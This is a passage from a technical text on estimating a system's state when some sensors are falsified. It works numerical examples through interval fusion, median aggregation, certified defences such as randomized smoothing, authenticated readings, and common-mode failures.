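Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Even checking whether a system satisfies the 2s condition is hard in a similar sense. But the problem is easy for some systems. A linear system's behaviour is a combination of *modes*, patterns that each grow, fade or oscillate at their own rate. If each mode can be observed by at least 2s + 1 sensors, a fast method can recover the state. When no two independent modes share a rate,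 every system whose state can be recovered meets this condition.

The difficult systems have several parts that behave alike. Mao and colleagues prove hardness using a system in which nothing changes from one step to the next. A grid estimator treats a single round of readings the same way.

When a set of sensors fails the test, Mishra and colleagues' program looks for a smaller group within it that also fails. It then shortens the search by skipping every set that contains this group. Shoukry and Tabuada instead improve an estimate step by step, which takes little computing power. In their simulations, this took about a tenth as long as earlier methods.

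Fawzi and colleagues also offer a faster method, which can fail where the full search succeeds. The full search looks for the state that requires the fewest sensors to be false, while the faster method looks for the state with the smallest total disagreement with the sensor readings. When equally weighted sensors all measure one quantity, the faster method gives the median of their readings.

Suppose three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 0, and the operator gives one of them ten times the weight of each of the others because it is more precise. An attacker makes that sensor report 1, while the other two correctly report 0. The total weighted disagreement is 10 for an estimate of 0 but only 2 for an estimate of 1, so the shortcut returns 1. The full search returns 0 because that estimate requires only one sensor to be false.

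### Fusing overlapping intervals

*Interval fusion*, which Keith Marzullo introduced in 1990, avoids the search. Each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value, and the operator assumes that at most f of the n ranges are wrong. The fused range runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least n − f ranges cover.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three correct sensors report the intervals [9, 11], [9.5, 11.5] and [8.8, 10.8]. Two false ones report [10.6, 12.6] and [10.7, 12.7].

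| Sensors and assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest three, none false | [9.5, 10.8] |
| All five, at most two false | [9.5, 11.5] |
| All five, at most one false | [10.6, 11.0] |

If the operator allows for two false sensors, the result still contains 10, because all three honest ranges cover it. But its midpoint is 10.5 instead of 10.15, so the attacker has made the estimate somewhat less accurate. A plain average of the five midpoints would be further off, at 10.72.

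The attacker can't push the upper end past 11.5. At least three ranges have to cover that end, and at most two are false, so it must lie inside an honest range. If the false sensors reported [13, 15] instead, their ranges would no longer overlap the honest ones, and the result would return to [9.5, 10.8]. An attacker therefore does more harm with slightly wrong readings than with wildly wrong ones.

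The width of the result is also limited. Each end of the result lies in at least three of the five ranges, and any two groups of three share at least one range. The shared range contains both ends, so the result can't be wider than that range. With five sensors, the shared range might be false, so the operator should reject any range wider than the sensor's known precision allows. With seven sensors, two of them false, at least one of the shared ranges is correct.

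If the operator allows for only one false sensor when there are two, the result is [10.6, 11.0], which excludes the true value. This is also the narrowest interval in the table, so assuming too few false sensors can produce a wrong estimate that looks unusually reliable.

The median is another form of *robust aggregation*, which limits how far a minority of inputs can move the result. The median of the five midpoints is 10.5. If at least three of the five are honest, the median must lie between the lowest and highest honest midpoints, which here are 9.8 and 10.5.

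### Guarantees for models that read several inputs

The 2s condition doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because no simple matrix shows which inputs determine the network's output. *Certified defences* instead prove that the model's answer for one particular input can't change if an attacker alters that input by no more than a stated limit.

MMCert, a 2024 defence for models with several types of input, runs the model on only a small random sample of each input, such as some pixels from a camera image and some from a depth image. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is in that vote's sample.

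Suppose both images have 10,000 pixels, each vote uses 100 pixels from each image, and the correct answer wins 90% of the votes. If an attacker changes 20 pixels in each image, about 67% of the votes use no changed pixels. At most 33% of the votes can switch, so the correct answer still wins with at least 57%. It is guaranteed to keep its majority with up to 25 changed pixels in each image, whatever their new values.

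Smaller samples give stronger guarantees. With ten pixels from each image, the limit would rise to about 250 changed pixels if the correct answer still won 90% of the votes. But a model given only one pixel in a thousand will usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Running the model hundreds of times per frame is also a problem for a car that needs several answers a second.

This guarantee assumes a limit on how many pixels the attacker changes, but no limit on how much each pixel changes. It covers an attacker who repaints 25 pixels in each image, but not one who changes every pixel by a single brightness step, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels.

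*Randomized smoothing* guarantees the result against small changes to every pixel. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and again takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct answer wins 90% of the votes, no set of pixel changes can alter the result as long as the square root of the sum of their squares is below 1.28σ. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, changing 10,000 pixels by 1/255 each gives 0.39. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 protects only up to 0.32, which is not enough. Noise of 0.5 protects up to 0.64, but noise that strong will probably cause the model to make more ordinary errors.

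Both guarantees apply to one input at a time. A certified object detector could still make an ordinary mistake. If an attacker exceeds the limit in a few frames, the detector could also pass false positions to a tracker, which would then calculate a false speed from them.

### Genuine readings from time to time

Estimators that tolerate false readings from some sensors need enough correct readings from others, but the occasional authenticated readings described earlier limit the error even if an attacker can alter the messages from every sensor. In an example from Jovanov and Pajic, two sensors share a network. Their messages fit into the available time if every second message carries a cryptographic code, but not if all of them do.

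How much protection genuine readings give depends on how often they arrive and on how fast errors grow. The table uses the earlier noiseless filter, with a gain of 0.2 and an alarm limit of 1.0. It shows the largest error that an attacker can cause between genuine readings if they know when these will arrive:

| System | Genuine readings | Attacker who stays hidden | Attacker who accepts being caught |
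|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car (a = 1) | Every 10th | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Parked car (a = 1) | Every 50th | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Tipping pole (a = 1.1) | Every 10th | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Tipping pole (a = 1.1) | Every 50th | 2.0 | About 300 |

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can do less harm to the tipping pole than to the parked car. Once the pole's error exceeds 2.0, it grows by more than 0.2 per step, and no false reading that passes the check can reduce it. The next genuine reading will then expose the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind being detected can cause a huge error before that reading arrives, so in an unstable system the genuine readings have to arrive before an error can do serious damage.

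Unpredictable timing would help, because if the attacker in this example didn't know which reading would be genuine, they could be sure of staying hidden only by never letting the predicted error exceed 1.0. Jovanov and Pajic assume that the attacker knows the schedule. They show how to calculate the possible error for any schedule and how to design one that keeps the error within a chosen limit.

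The codes, like the signatures on messages between vehicles, don't prove that the content is true. If a GPS receiver accepts a counterfeit satellite signal, it will attach a valid code to a false position.

### When every input is slightly false

If an attacker can change every reading, no method can fully recover the state from those readings alone. In the three-thermometer example at the start, adding 1 °C to every reading gives the same data as a room that is 1 °C warmer.

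The median also moves by 1, so it doesn't help. Unlike the linear classifier described earlier, though, it doesn't amplify small changes. If no reading moves by more than 1, neither does the median.

Interval fusion tolerates small changes to every sensor, because a range counts as correct whenever it contains the true value. If an attacker adds 0.6 to each of the three honest ranges in the example, and the operator allows for one false sensor, two of the ranges still contain the true value of 10, and so does the result, [9.6, 11.6]. If the attacker adds 1.1, only one range still contains 10, and the result, [10.1, 12.1], does not. The width of the ranges therefore provides a margin for small changes to any number of sensors, but changes that exceed this margin make many sensors false at once.

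An attacker might also falsify different sensors' readings at different times. Fawzi and colleagues, Shoukry and Tabuada, and Mishra and colleagues all assume that the set of captured sensors stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues argue that capturing a sensor usually takes much longer than computing an estimate. But an attacker who already controls the network could falsify one reading at each step, from a different sensor each time. In a system with five sensors, every sensor would have sent a false reading after five steps, so a method that looks for sensors with no false readings would find none.

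### When sensors share a weakness

A limit on the number of false sensors is most plausible when an attacker has to compromise each one separately. Suppose five sensors each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%. If there is also a 1% chance that one software flaw exposes all five, the total rises to about 1.1%. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, and adding more sensors of the same type would do little to reduce it. A shared cause also made a majority fail in the A320 accident near Perpignan and among the five copies of a language model that read the same misleading posts.

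Operators need to count the computers or connections an attacker would have to break into, as well as the sensors. Suppose nine sensors measure the same quantity and send their readings through three computers, three sensors to each. The system can tolerate four false sensors but only one compromised computer, because an attacker who takes over two computers controls six sensors. Giving each sensor its own connection would force the attacker to break into at least five connections, provided that they don't share a password or a software flaw.
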